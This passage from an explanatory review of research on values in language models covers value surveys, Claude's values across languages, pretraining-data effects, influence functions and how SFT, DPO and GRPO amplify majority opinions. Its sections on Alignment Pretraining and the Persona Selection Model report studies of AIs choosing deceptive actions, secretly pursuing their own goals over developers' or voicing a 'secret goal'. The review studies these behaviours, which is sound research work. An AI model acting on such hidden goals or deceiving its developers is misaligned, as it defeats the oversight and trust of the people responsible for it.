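These low scores are hard to interpret because the human map comes from disagreements among 35 people, while each model's map comes from differences between its own repeated runs, which may be mostly noise. A model that reproduced the most common human viewpoint exactly in every run would have no map and therefore no score. Two Qwen models each gave identical rankings in every run, so the method could not assess them.

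A simpler comparison avoids this problem by correlating a model's average ranking with the closest of the three human viewpoints. The median correlation was 0.14 and the highest 0.33, so the resemblance is still weak. But when Zheng and colleagues reworded the prompt for GPT-5.1, its average rankings under the two wordings correlated at only 0.10 at one setting and 0.30 at the other. Two rankings that differ this much can't both closely match the same human viewpoint.

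### Are models outside the human range?

The largest comparison, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), reaches a stronger conclusion. It tested 106 models with 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and priorities. Each question was placed in 625 invented situations that varied economic pressure, social norms, risk and social rank, for a total of about 150,000 queries per model. The study converted the models' answers, and those of about 95,000 people surveyed between 2017 and 2022, into scores on Schwartz's ten values and compared them.

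Each model and each country then becomes a cloud of points in a space with ten dimensions. The distance between two clouds, the 2-Wasserstein distance, combines the gap between their averages with the difference in their spread:

distance² = (gap between averages)² + (difference in spread)

When there is only one value and both clouds are bell-shaped, the second term is the squared difference between their standard deviations. If the averages are 0.3 apart and the standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.2, the squared distance is 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10, and the difference in averages accounts for 90% of it.

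Most models were further from their nearest country than the two most dissimilar countries were from each other (0.484). The shifted average accounted for about 91.9% of the squared gap. Of 21 representative models, 11 also had less overall variation in their answers than the least varied country. Zhang and colleagues conclude that advanced models have "crystallized" around a narrow value core outside the range of human diversity.

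Comparing models with countries is a demanding test, however, because a country's average smooths out the differences between its people, so national averages lie close together. The average person in the survey was 0.527 from the global average, more than the largest distance between two countries, so many individuals would fail the same test. A single model is more like one respondent than a country, which makes individuals the fairer comparison. Many models are still far from the global average by that standard. The 12 closed models listed in the paper average about 0.95 from the global human average, nearly twice the figure for people.

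Differences in procedure may explain part of the shift. People answered about their own lives, while models answered within invented situations, many of them stressful. The paper's formulas also let a model's agreement with a statement count for or against a value, while people's answers are simply averaged. If the code follows the formulas, this difference alone would move the models' averages.

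### Swing, rigidity and the value core

Zhang and colleagues describe two tendencies that seem to conflict. "Swing" means a model's answers change when researchers repeat a question or reword it slightly. "Rigidity" means the answers keep returning to a particular stance and are hard to correct. The proposed value core would explain both, because answers would vary around a fixed centre.

The researchers demonstrated these tendencies with a task that has no moral content, predicting which emoji a tweet's author had used. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 answered each question five times at a setting that allows little randomness. On over half of the questions, the answers were not all the same. To measure rigidity, they subtracted accuracy from consistency, the share of runs that gave the most frequent answer. A model that gives the same answer in four runs out of five, and the right answer in one,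 scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. GPT-4o averaged 0.39 and DeepSeek-V3 0.53.

A high score means that a model often makes the same mistake, which may have nothing to do with values. The task also included no attempt to correct the model. Later in the same study, prompts alone shifted most of the values tested in two small models, which weakens the case that models are rigid in general.

The idea of a single core also has to account for large differences between models. These figures come from the paper's own results:

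| Model | Distance from human average | Spread | Highest three values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.07 | 0.065 | Stimulation, self-direction, hedonism |
| GPT-5 | 0.97 | 0.150 | Stimulation, hedonism, universalism |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.453 | Stimulation, achievement, conformity |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.61 | 0.480 | Achievement, stimulation, conformity |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.51 | 0.128 | Universalism, hedonism, benevolence |
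| Hunyuan 7B | 0.41 | 0.181 | Hedonism, power, benevolence |

Claude Opus 4.6 has more than seven times the spread of GPT-4.1 mini, and Hunyuan 7B is closer to the human average than the average person is. The paper reports an average spread of 0.159 for the closed models, but the 12 figures it lists average 0.186. Both averages are higher than the open models' 0.110, although the paper describes the closed models as more fully crystallized.

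Zhang and colleagues also sorted the survey respondents into five types and found the type closest to each model. Nine of the 12 closed models, six of them from OpenAI, were closest to the "Dynamic Challenger", a type high in stimulation, power and self-direction that makes up 10.5% of people. Gemini, Doubao and one of the two Claude models were closest to a different type, and only one of the ten open models matched the Dynamic Challenger. None of the 12 closed models had power among its top three values, so even the nearest type can describe a model poorly. The results fit several clusters of value profiles, some specific to a developer, better than one profile shared by all models. Mazeika and colleagues found that capable models rank outcomes similarly, but that finding concerns different questions, so it doesn't show whether models share one value profile.

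### What a survey question measures

The value scores in these results depend on how the researchers matched survey questions to values. Five language models labelled each question with the values it measured, and the researchers used the majority's choice. All five matched a question about how important friends are in the respondent's life to stimulation and conformity, so a model that rates friends as very important scores higher on those two values. Benevolence seems a more natural fit, since the paper defines it as concern for the welfare of people close to oneself. The agreement among the five models is only weak evidence that the labels are right, because similar models may make the same mistake.

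In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked people how similar various texts were to their own thoughts, and checked whether those who agreed with a text also tended to score high on the value it was supposed to express. In samples from two earlier datasets, only 5% of the items in one and 10% in the other matched their labels. The team then built its own test from 520 replies to realistic requests, linking a reply to a value only if people's agreement with it correlated with their questionnaire scores for that value.

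On this test, 44 models tended to rank benevolence, security and self-direction high, and tradition, power and achievement low. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, stimulation came first for nine of the 12 closed models, and no model had security in its top three. The two studies used different models and questions, but the way they linked items to values is a plausible cause of the disagreement. The links in *Value Portrait* contain errors too. With 5,200 combinations of reply and value and about 46 raters per reply, chance would produce roughly 220 correlations above the cut-off, and Han and colleagues found 549.

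Mislabelled questions would not create a difference between models and people if both gave the same answers and were scored the same way. The evidence that many models answer the World Values Survey unusually is therefore stronger than the evidence that they value stimulation highly.

### Values in real conversations

Anthropic's first study of the values its Claude models express in ordinary use, *Values in the Wild* (2025), started with 700,000 anonymised conversations. According to VentureBeat, about 308,000 remained after the researchers filtered for subjective content. The study identified more than 3,000 values in Claude's replies. Claude mostly supported the values users expressed, and strongly resisted them in 3.0% of conversations, typically when a request was likely to break Anthropic's usage policy.

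A list of thousands of values is hard to compare across models. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* reduced it to four axes. The researchers grouped the 3,307 values by meaning into 339. They then sampled 309,815 conversations about subjective tasks, divided equally among three models and 20 languages, and had Claude mark each of the 339 values as present or absent in the replies. After adjusting for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, they looked for values that tended to appear together:

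| Axis | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference–caution | Accommodating what the user wants | Guarding against risk and harm |
| Warmth–rigor | Encouragement and positivity | Accuracy and precision |
| Depth–brevity | Nuance and explanation | Doing only what the user asked |
| Candor–execution | Openness about uncertainty | A polished, confident result |

The four axes capture 15% of the variation. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* specifies that this means the variation left after the adjustments. If the 339 values were unrelated and equally variable, any four axes would capture only about 1%. But the four axes still leave most of the differences between conversations undescribed.

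The axes do not match Schwartz's circle of human values. Deference and caution are opposite ends of an axis here, but the values they resemble, conformity and security, are neighbours on the circle. This difference may reflect Claude's job more than its nature, because a human adviser also has to choose between doing what a client wants and warning against it.

The models differed modestly. Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards deference, warmth and brevity, Opus 4.6 towards rigor, deference and brevity, and Opus 4.7 towards caution and depth. On the first axis, which runs from deference to caution, Opus 4.7 was 0.24 standard deviations towards caution and Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 towards deference. If each model's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time.

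The differences between languages were largest on the warmth–rigor and candor–execution axes. Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigor in English and Russian. It leaned furthest towards candor in Dutch and towards execution in Indonesian. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of its quality.

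Because Claude did the labelling, an axis may partly reflect which values Claude tends to group together. If Claude tends not to label warm replies as rigorous even when they are, warmth and rigour will look like opposites. The profiles match what users and Anthropic staff say about the models, but those people already knew which model they were describing.

Anthropic trained Claude to express some of the values that the study measures. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks for warmth, caution and honesty, and each model went through its own version of character training, so finding these values in Claude's replies is not evidence that they arose unplanned. The differences between languages are more likely to be unplanned, since the constitution does not specify any. Anthropic suggests that they may come from how much training text each language has and what kind of writing it contains,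 but has not yet traced them to either.

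## What the pretraining text contributes

Tracing a value-like pattern to the training text is hard because a corpus can hold trillions of tokens, and training on all of them adjusts the same weights. Researchers can compare a model's leanings with the contents of its corpus, compare base models trained on different text, estimate the influence of single documents, or change the text and retrain. The evidence gets stronger from the first method to the last, and only retraining directly shows what a change in the text does.

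### Matching a model with its corpus

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled between 175,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of four open pretraining corpora and used language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 5% leaned left or right, with between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The true ratio may be higher, because in a test on news articles the models recognised 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones.

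The team also scored each corpus on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare:

stance = (S − O)/(S + O)

S is the number of documents that support a policy and O the number that oppose it, so 60 documents in favour and 40 against give 0.2. The researchers scored the models on 239 statements from European voting guides, collecting 2,160 answers to each, in varied wordings. The models' stances correlated with those of their pretraining corpora at about 0.9 for OLMo 3, 0.88 for Falcon 2 and 0.66 for Pythia. Pythia's figure could be due to chance, because the comparison covered only eight issues.

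Ceron and colleagues say that these correlations don't establish a cause. They are weak evidence even that each model follows its own corpus, because the corpora's stances correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. If Falcon's stances correlate at 0.88 with those of its own corpus, they must correlate at 0.71 or more with those of any corpus that has a 0.96 correlation with Falcon's, including ones Falcon never trained on.

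Corpora differ more between languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that the share of web data from state media was highest for Uyghur, at 17.8%. A model's Uyghur training text may therefore come from very different writers than its English training text. This makes Anthropic's explanation for Claude's differences between languages plausible, but testing it would require comparing models.

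### Comparing base models

Yu and colleagues tested seven base models and found that Qwen2.5 7B separated the moral foundations most clearly. It is harder to tell whether such differences between base models come from the pretraining text.

Reward models allow a closely controlled comparison. A reward model scores answers during post-training, and developers usually make one by training an existing language model on people's choices between answers. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and half asking for the worst. For each prompt, they recorded the score that each model gave to every token in its vocabulary as a reply.

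The researchers then compared how the models ranked words that psychologists associate with agency, the pursuit of one's own goals, and with communion, the forming of relationships. Llama-based models ranked agency words such as "success" higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words such as "love" higher. The pattern reversed when the researchers asked for the worst thing. On average, the ten top-scoring tokens for Gemma included five communion words and no agency words, while those for Llama included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

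The pretrained versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave to these words. To find which words separated two models most, the team used the score

½(p + q)(log q − log p)

where p is the word's probability in Gemma and q its probability in Llama. The first factor stops words that neither model would ever say from dominating the list. For the post-trained versions of these two models, "Freedom" scored 0.50, the highest of more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" scored −0.39, the second lowest. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion weights.

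Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on the Llama and Gemma base models, using identical preference data and settings. In one run with about 77,000 preferences, the gap between the two narrowed at first but stopped closing about a third of the way through. More preference data reduced the gap, and overcoming it seemed to require roughly 100,000 preferences or more. In an exploratory test, a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 preferences.

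This experiment separates the effect of the base model from that of the preference data. But Llama and Gemma differ in architecture, vocabulary and training recipe as well as pretraining text, so the result traces the difference to the pretraining stage without showing that the text caused it.

Models trained only on old text give a more extreme contrast, but they have the same problem. Talkie, a model with 13 billion weights, learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had people predict whether Talkie or GPT-5.5 would judge morally contested situations to be good, bad or neither. They warn that no available model differs from Talkie only in its cutoff date, and that talking to a model trained on old text doesn't establish what people of the period believed.

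### Estimating the influence of one document

Comparing whole models also does not show which documents mattered. The ideal test would be to remove one document, retrain the model and measure how its answer changes, but this would take a full training run for every document. An influence function estimates this change from a single trained model.

The estimate relies on gradients. The gradient of the loss on a text is a list with one number for each weight, which gives how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. If a document and an answer have similar gradients, a change in the weights that makes the document more probable usually makes the answer more probable too. The basic formula is

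influence = g(answer) · H⁻¹ g(document)

where g is the gradient and H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the training loss curves as the weights move.

In a model with a single weight, the influence is the product of the two gradients divided by the curvature. Gradients of 2 and 3 and a curvature of 4 give an influence of 1.5. Dividing this by the number of training documents gives the estimated rise in the answer's loss if the developers had left the document out. With a curvature of 12, the influence falls to 0.5. The loss on the other documents then rises faster as the weight moves from its trained value, so leaving one document out changes the weight less.

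The Hessian makes the method require a lot of computation. For a model with 7 billion weights, it would have 49 billion billion entries, far too many to compute. The method also needs a separate gradient for every document. Anthropic researchers applied an approximation to models with 50 billion weights in 2023. *TiKMiX* (2025) reports that scoring documents one by one still takes too much computation at the scale of pretraining, so it estimates the influence of whole groups of documents instead.

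The result is also approximate because the formula assumes that training has reached the exact minimum of the loss, and developers usually stop earlier. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the data.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested how often influence functions find the right text. They removed every sentence they could find with a certain grammatical construction from a corpus, trained one model with those sentences and another without, and kept the test questions that only the first model got right. The removed sentences should be among the most influential for those questions. For constructions like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the construction. For reflexives, as in "The boy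 hurt himself", the figure was at most 30%, although a standard keyword search found them every time.

Facts were harder to trace to the training text. For a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, the influential sentences for a model trained on Wikipedia often mentioned only Paris or only France. Across all the facts tested, 66% of the top-ranked sentences named just one of the two things and 19% named both. Some of the sentences that named only one may still have helped the model. There was also indirect support in the grammar tests, where a sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

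Values are likely to be even harder to trace to particular documents. Sindlinger and colleagues chose properties that plausibly depend on specific sentences. If the closeness of kindness and fairness comes from thousands of ordinary words, as the theory of word embeddings suggests, no small set of documents, such as the ten most influential, would explain much of it.

A less compute-intensive approach is to search the corpus for text that resembles the model's output. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) searched the public training data of OLMo 2 32B for text resembling the model's moral reasoning. More than 90% of the documents retrieved for English came from one large web crawl, but a source that makes up most of a corpus will supply most of the matches regardless of its content.

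### Changing the text and training again

Retraining avoids these approximations but takes a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar, used about 5,700 processor-hours of retraining to check its influence estimates. Most researchers have therefore continued pretraining a finished model on a small, selected corpus.

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, did this early on with GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. They collected six similarly sized corpora from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news sites and Reddit forums, and removed text that a classifier marked as hateful. They then tested the models with the political compass, a 62-statement questionnaire that scores social and economic views separately from −10 (liberal or left) to 10 (conservative or right).

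Training on left- or right-leaning text generally moved the models in the same political direction. The largest highlighted change was in RoBERTa, whose social score went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, RoBERTa's social score moved by 1.60 after training on Reddit and 0.64 after training on news, while its economic score moved by 0.90 and 0.61, respectively. Training for longer or on more partisan text did not push the scores to the extremes.

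The shifts also affected other tasks. Feng and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech. The version whose pretraining included left-leaning news scored 89.9% on hate speech against Black people, compared with 88.0% for the version whose pretraining included right-leaning Reddit posts. On hate speech against white people, the left-leaning version scored 86.2% and the right-leaning version scored 86.9%. These differences are small, but they link a change in the pretraining text to a change in a model's behavior outside a questionnaire.

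How writers express a value matters as well as how often they mention it. In *Assert, don't describe* (2026), training on evaluative, moralised text shifted a model's reasoning about animal welfare more than training on concrete descriptions of the same scenes. Counting the documents that discuss animal suffering would not reveal this difference.

Continued pretraining shows that new text can shift a model's leanings, but not where the original leanings came from. RoBERTa's starting score of 2.97 came from text that Feng and colleagues did not change. Researchers have to alter the corpus and pretrain from scratch to explain those original leanings.

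### Text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how pretraining text about AI affects a model's behavior. A web corpus contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and the researchers suspected that a model learns from these how an AI assistant behaves and then acts the same way. They compared four models with 6.9 billion weights, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality and longer documents.

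One model was trained on the unfiltered text. For the second, a blocklist removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the data, and repeats of the remaining text replaced it. The other two were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents included news articles, research papers and stories about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

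The test consisted of 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from material on AI safety. Each question described a situation and offered two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it pursue the developers' goals or secretly pursue the AI's own. The team told the model in the prompt that it was an AI assistant. The misalignment score is the share of questions on which the model picked the bad action. The team wrote synthetic documents about situations like those in the 2,671 questions based on articles, but wrote none for the 1,503 questions based on textbooks.

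| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Text about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Text about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 45% to 9% is large, and the similar drop on the textbook questions shows that the model did not just memorise answers to situations it had read about. The evidence that text about bad AI makes models worse is weaker, because adding more of it raised the score by six points on one set of questions and not at all on the other. Guessing would give 50%, so a score of 51% is not evidence of a general preference for the bad action.

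All four models then went through the same post-training: 2.15 million example conversations, then DPO on 270,000 pairs of answers. When a prompt also asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the unfiltered model scored 34% and the one with added text about well-behaved AI scored 9%. The gap had shrunk from 36 points to 25. More targeted post-training might have narrowed it further, since the safety examples mostly concerned users' harmful requests rather than an AI's own deception or pursuit of power.

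Adding the text only in about the last tenth of pretraining, with about a tenth as many synthetic tokens, gave most of the benefit of including it throughout. After post-training, models scored 13.2% when the text had been present throughout and 15.2% when it had been added only in a short extra stage at the end.

The results show that pretraining text can determine how a model answers questions about what an AI assistant will do. They are much weaker evidence about values in general, because every question concerned an AI's own conduct. A model could learn that AI assistants defer to their developers without changing how it ranks kindness against power. The researchers trained only one model per condition, and the questions could not test whether a model would carry out the action it picked.

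In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing values in general. They inserted short first-person reflections, written to follow a list of moral principles, into about 10% of the pretraining documents. They trained one model with 3 billion weights on these reflections throughout pretraining, and another on the same reflections only near the end. They then gave both models identical post-training and tested them on dilemmas that set 16 values against one another. The model trained on the reflections throughout ranked truthfulness and justice highest. The model trained on them only near the end ranked learning and creativity highest, as did models trained without them.

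Timing therefore mattered more here than in *Alignment Pretraining*. This may be because a model can learn late in training what an AI does in a certain kind of situation, while changing its priorities across many situations takes longer. But the two studies also differed in model size, text and post-training, and no experiment has separated these factors. In Minder and colleagues' smaller models, which had 1.7 billion weights and a fifth of the training text, even including reflections from the start did not change the ranking of values.

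In both studies, the researchers wrote the added text to produce the values they then measured. This shows that text can produce values, but patterns that nobody planned have to come from ordinary text. The best evidence about ordinary text is the filtered model in *Alignment Pretraining*, which was trained without most human writing about AI and scored 14 points lower on the article questions. The comparison is imperfect because the filter also removed neutral information about AI.

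### One corpus, many speakers

A corpus mixes text from many speakers, and a model has to predict all of them, so there is no single set of values for it to absorb. How often a subject appears is also a poor guide to whether writers approve of it. Newspapers, for example, report many murders but hardly ever condone them.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, the documents about well-behaved AI often describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it. These documents added many mentions of bad behaviour to the corpus, but they lowered the misalignment score far more than removing the subject did. After post-training, the model trained on extra text about badly behaved AI chose the bad action less often than the unfiltered model.

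Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, set out an account of how this works. During pretraining, a model learns to simulate the people and characters in its corpus, because knowing who is speaking helps to predict what comes next. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. A simple way to write the idea is as a weighted average over speakers:

P(answer | prompt) = sum over speakers of P(speaker | prompt) × P(answer | speaker, prompt)

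Suppose, using invented numbers, that forum users wrote 90% of the text on whether eating meat is wrong, and 20% of them say yes. Philosophers wrote the other 10%, and 80% of them say yes. If the prompt gives no clue about the speaker, the model should give "yes" a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. If the prompt looks like a philosophy journal and raises the probability that the speaker is a philosopher to 90%, the probability of "yes" becomes 0.74. The corpus and the model's weights are the same in both cases. Post-training can have a similar effect by making one kind of speaker the default.

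The output of models trained on historical text depends heavily on the prompt. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on Polish text from before 1918. When the researchers gave them the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", a model with 107 million weights produced a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper, and one with 349 million wrote a demographic analysis with invented figures. When the larger model received a neutral opening for a news report from Warsaw, it produced a birth notice. The models learned prejudice from the text, but these samples can't show how often it would appear without such a prompt.

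Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a common example in writing about AI risk, and the researchers find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded this goal. The model more likely supplied what a character with a secret goal would say, so its answer is poor evidence that Claude pursues paperclips in other settings.

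*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for character traits form in a model's activations early in pretraining. Steering the post-trained model with these early directions still changes how strongly it expresses the traits, so post-training seems to reuse characters that the model learned from the corpus.

Other evidence fits this account less well. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models further on stories about human characters, and the assistant picked up some of the characters' habits. Many of these habits were arbitrary, such as mentioning crows after an unrelated trigger, and are unlikely to belong to any character in the pretraining text. Marks and colleagues are themselves unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour character selection explains.

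## What fine-tuning and its objective contribute

After pretraining, a model can answer a contested question as many different speakers would, and post-training narrows this range. Post-training uses example answers, comparisons or rewards, which often conflict because the people and models that produced them disagree. The objective, the formula that training minimises, partly determines whether the finished model reproduces this disagreement, adopts the majority view or keeps its earlier leaning.

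### Three objectives and a divided set of answers

Suppose that a survey question x has two possible answers, a and b, and that a share p of the training examples favours a. The SFT loss for one example is

loss = −log π(y | x)

where y is the example's answer and π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives it, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The average loss over all the examples is −p log π(a | x) − (1 − p) log π(b | x), which is lowest when π(a | x) = p. If 70% of the examples favour a, SFT therefore pushes the model to give a a probability of 0.7, whatever probability it gave before.

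DPO learns from pairs, with a chosen answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂:

loss = −log σ(β [log(π(y₁ | x)/π₀(y₁ | x)) − log(π(y₂ | x)/π₀(y₂ | x))])

Here π₀ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from the start of this stage. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a setting, often 0.1. The square brackets contain the amount by which training has raised the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. If a is the chosen answer in a share p of the pairs and b in the rest, the average loss is lowest when

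π(a | x)/π(b | x) = π₀(a | x)/π₀(b | x) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

With β = 0.1 and a 70% share, the last factor is (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800. A model that started with even odds would then choose *a* more than 99.9% of the time. With a 50% share, the factor is 1 and the model's odds don't change. Real training may stop well short of this minimum, but the formula exaggerates majorities and preserves an earlier leaning when the new data are evenly divided.

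GRPO has the model write a group of G answers to each prompt and gives answer i a reward rᵢ. The advantage Aᵢ compares this reward with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards)/standard deviation of the group's rewards

loss = −(1/N) × sum over answers i and tokens t of min(ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ)

N is the number of tokens in the group. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The clip function limits this ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, usually 0.8 and 1.2, which removes the incentive to move the ratio far outside that range in one round.

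To represent disagreement, the trainer can draw one target for each group of answers, a with probability p and b otherwise, and reward only the answers that match it. If six of the eight answers in a group are a and the target is a, each a has an advantage of 0.58 and each b has an advantage of −1.73. If the target is b, the signs reverse. When 70% of the targets are a, the net push is always towards a, so GRPO rewards always giving the majority answer. But a group of eight identical answers gives no push, and a model that already gives one answer 99% of the time will produce such a group about 92% of the time.

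### How much models exaggerate a majority

Liu and colleagues tested all three objectives with questions from Pew Research Center polls in the United States. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people with no more than a high school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They kept only the questions on which the two groups' most common answers differed, which left 200 for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. They rephrased half of the questions in 25 ways each for training and held back the other half. They mixed the two groups' answers in 11 proportions, with one group's share running from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

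The team trained three base models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, along five paths, all starting with SFT. Before SFT, the models picked the first option listed at least 94.9% of the time, so the team could not measure what leaning they had from pretraining. In the main experiment, the earlier stages used an evenly divided corpus and only the last stage used the chosen mixture.

Two scores summarise the results. If n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gives each group's most common answer, then

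agreement = n₁/(n₁ + n₂)

Amplification measures how far agreement overshoots p, the share in the data. It equals agreement − p when p is above 0.5, and p − agreement when p is below 0.5. If 70% of the training answers are Democratic and the model gives the Democratic answer to 85% of the questions, the amplification is 15 points.

On party questions covered in training, amplification averaged 12.1 points for Llama, 11.5 for Qwen and 11.6 for OLMo. These averages leave out the 0%, 50% and 100% mixtures. A model that always sided with the majority would score 25, one that matched the data exactly would score 0, and one that stayed at 50% agreement regardless of the data would score −25.

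The training path mattered more than the model or the groups compared. Averaging the study's figures over the three models and three attributes gives:

| Training path | Covered questions | Uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, then GRPO | 4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, then DPO | 12.9 | −8.8 |

The two paths that end in GRPO amplify least, although GRPO's objective favours the majority most strongly. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because GRPO depends on variety among sampled answers. DPO leaves a model confident even when the data are evenly divided, so a GRPO stage after it has little variety to learn from.

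The scores for uncovered questions are negative but well above −25. Training on Democrats' answers to some questions therefore moved the models towards Democrats' answers to others, though by less than the share in the data. Depending on the model, the average score was between −5.4 and 0.8 for party and between −17.7 and −11.9 for education. The difference may be because someone's party predicts their other opinions better than their education does.

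Some of the amplification comes from how Liu and colleagues scored the answers, because they counted only each model's most probable option. A model that gave every Democratic answer a probability of 0.7 would match a 70% mixture exactly and still score 100% agreement. They therefore repeated the analysis with a score based on the full probabilities. Amplification persisted but was smaller on every path, and fell most for SFT.

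This second score can have the same problem, because it compares the model with two groups whose answers are often similar. If 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans choose an option, a model that gives it a 70% probability gets the maximum Democratic score. The check therefore doesn't show that the models' probabilities were more lopsided than the data. Users who always receive the most probable answer would see the exaggeration whether or not they were.

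When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, the amplification disappeared. A more Democratic corpus still produced a more Democratic model, but agreement on covered questions rose roughly in line with the Democratic share of the data. On uncovered questions, agreement changed less with that share than it did without reasoning.

### Which methods can undo a leaning

To see whether further training could remove a leaning, Liu and colleagues used SFT to make 11 versions of Llama whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%. A second round of SFT on data that were between 40% and 60% Democratic could bring every version to equal agreement. The SFT formula predicts this because its minimum depends only on the new examples.

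DPO on evenly divided data left the models close to where they had started, again as its formula predicts. Versions with an extreme leaning needed a clear majority of opposing examples to balance out. By the formula, a model that gives one answer 10,000 times the probability of the other would need about 72% opposing examples to make the two equally likely.

For some versions, GRPO could not produce equal agreement with any mixture of training data. A model with a strong leaning rarely samples the opposing answer, so GRPO rarely has one to reward. Paths that combined DPO and GRPO retained the most of the leaning. When GRPO came last, 4 of the 11 Llama versions, 5 of the Qwen versions and 8 of the OLMo versions never reached equal agreement. These longer paths also repeated the skewed mixture in their middle stage, so the last stage had more to undo.

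Some of SFT's ability to overwrite a leaning could come from its learning rate rather than its formula. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, was 40 times higher for SFT than for DPO and GRPO.

Two models with the same leaning can also differ in how easily it changes. The team tried five ways of pushing a model towards the opposing group and measured the flip rate, the share of answers matching the favoured group that switched to the opposing group's answer. These are the average flip rates for Llama models that favoured Democrats after two stages of training, grouped by their leaning after the first:

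| Intervention | Neutral at first | Republican at first | Democratic at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt mentions or endorses the opposing answer | 9% | 1% | 2% |
| Prompt orders the opposing answer | 39% | 2% | 14% |
| Steering towards the opposing answer | 30% | 5% | 8% |
| Halving the last stage's change to the weights | 13% | 59% | 1% |
| Fine-tuning on 40 opposing examples | 29% | 37% | 26% |

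Prompts most often swayed models that started out neutral. SFT on evenly divided data leaves a model with low confidence in its answers, and some of this uncertainty may survive the next stage. Models that had switched from Republican to Democratic resisted prompts but were the easiest to reverse by editing their weights. The test partly builds in this result, since halving the last change to the weights moves a model back towards its earlier state, but it does mean that the second stage had hidden the first leaning without erasing it. Prompting and weight editing produced similar patterns in Qwen and OLMo, but steering did not.

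### When ordinary training data set a model's stance

Liu and colleagues trained their models on opinions, whereas most post-training data are meant to teach a model to be useful. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families through training on such data. The SFT data were either WildChat, which contains real conversations with OpenAI chatbots, or Alpaca, which contains instructions and answers written by an OpenAI model.

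At regular points in training, each model answered 550 questions five times each. The questions covered 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Two researchers checked a sample of 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%. The team then computed each stance's drift magnitude and drift time. Drift magnitude is the change in the stance's average probability over a training stage. Drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before that probability comes close to its highest or lowest value.

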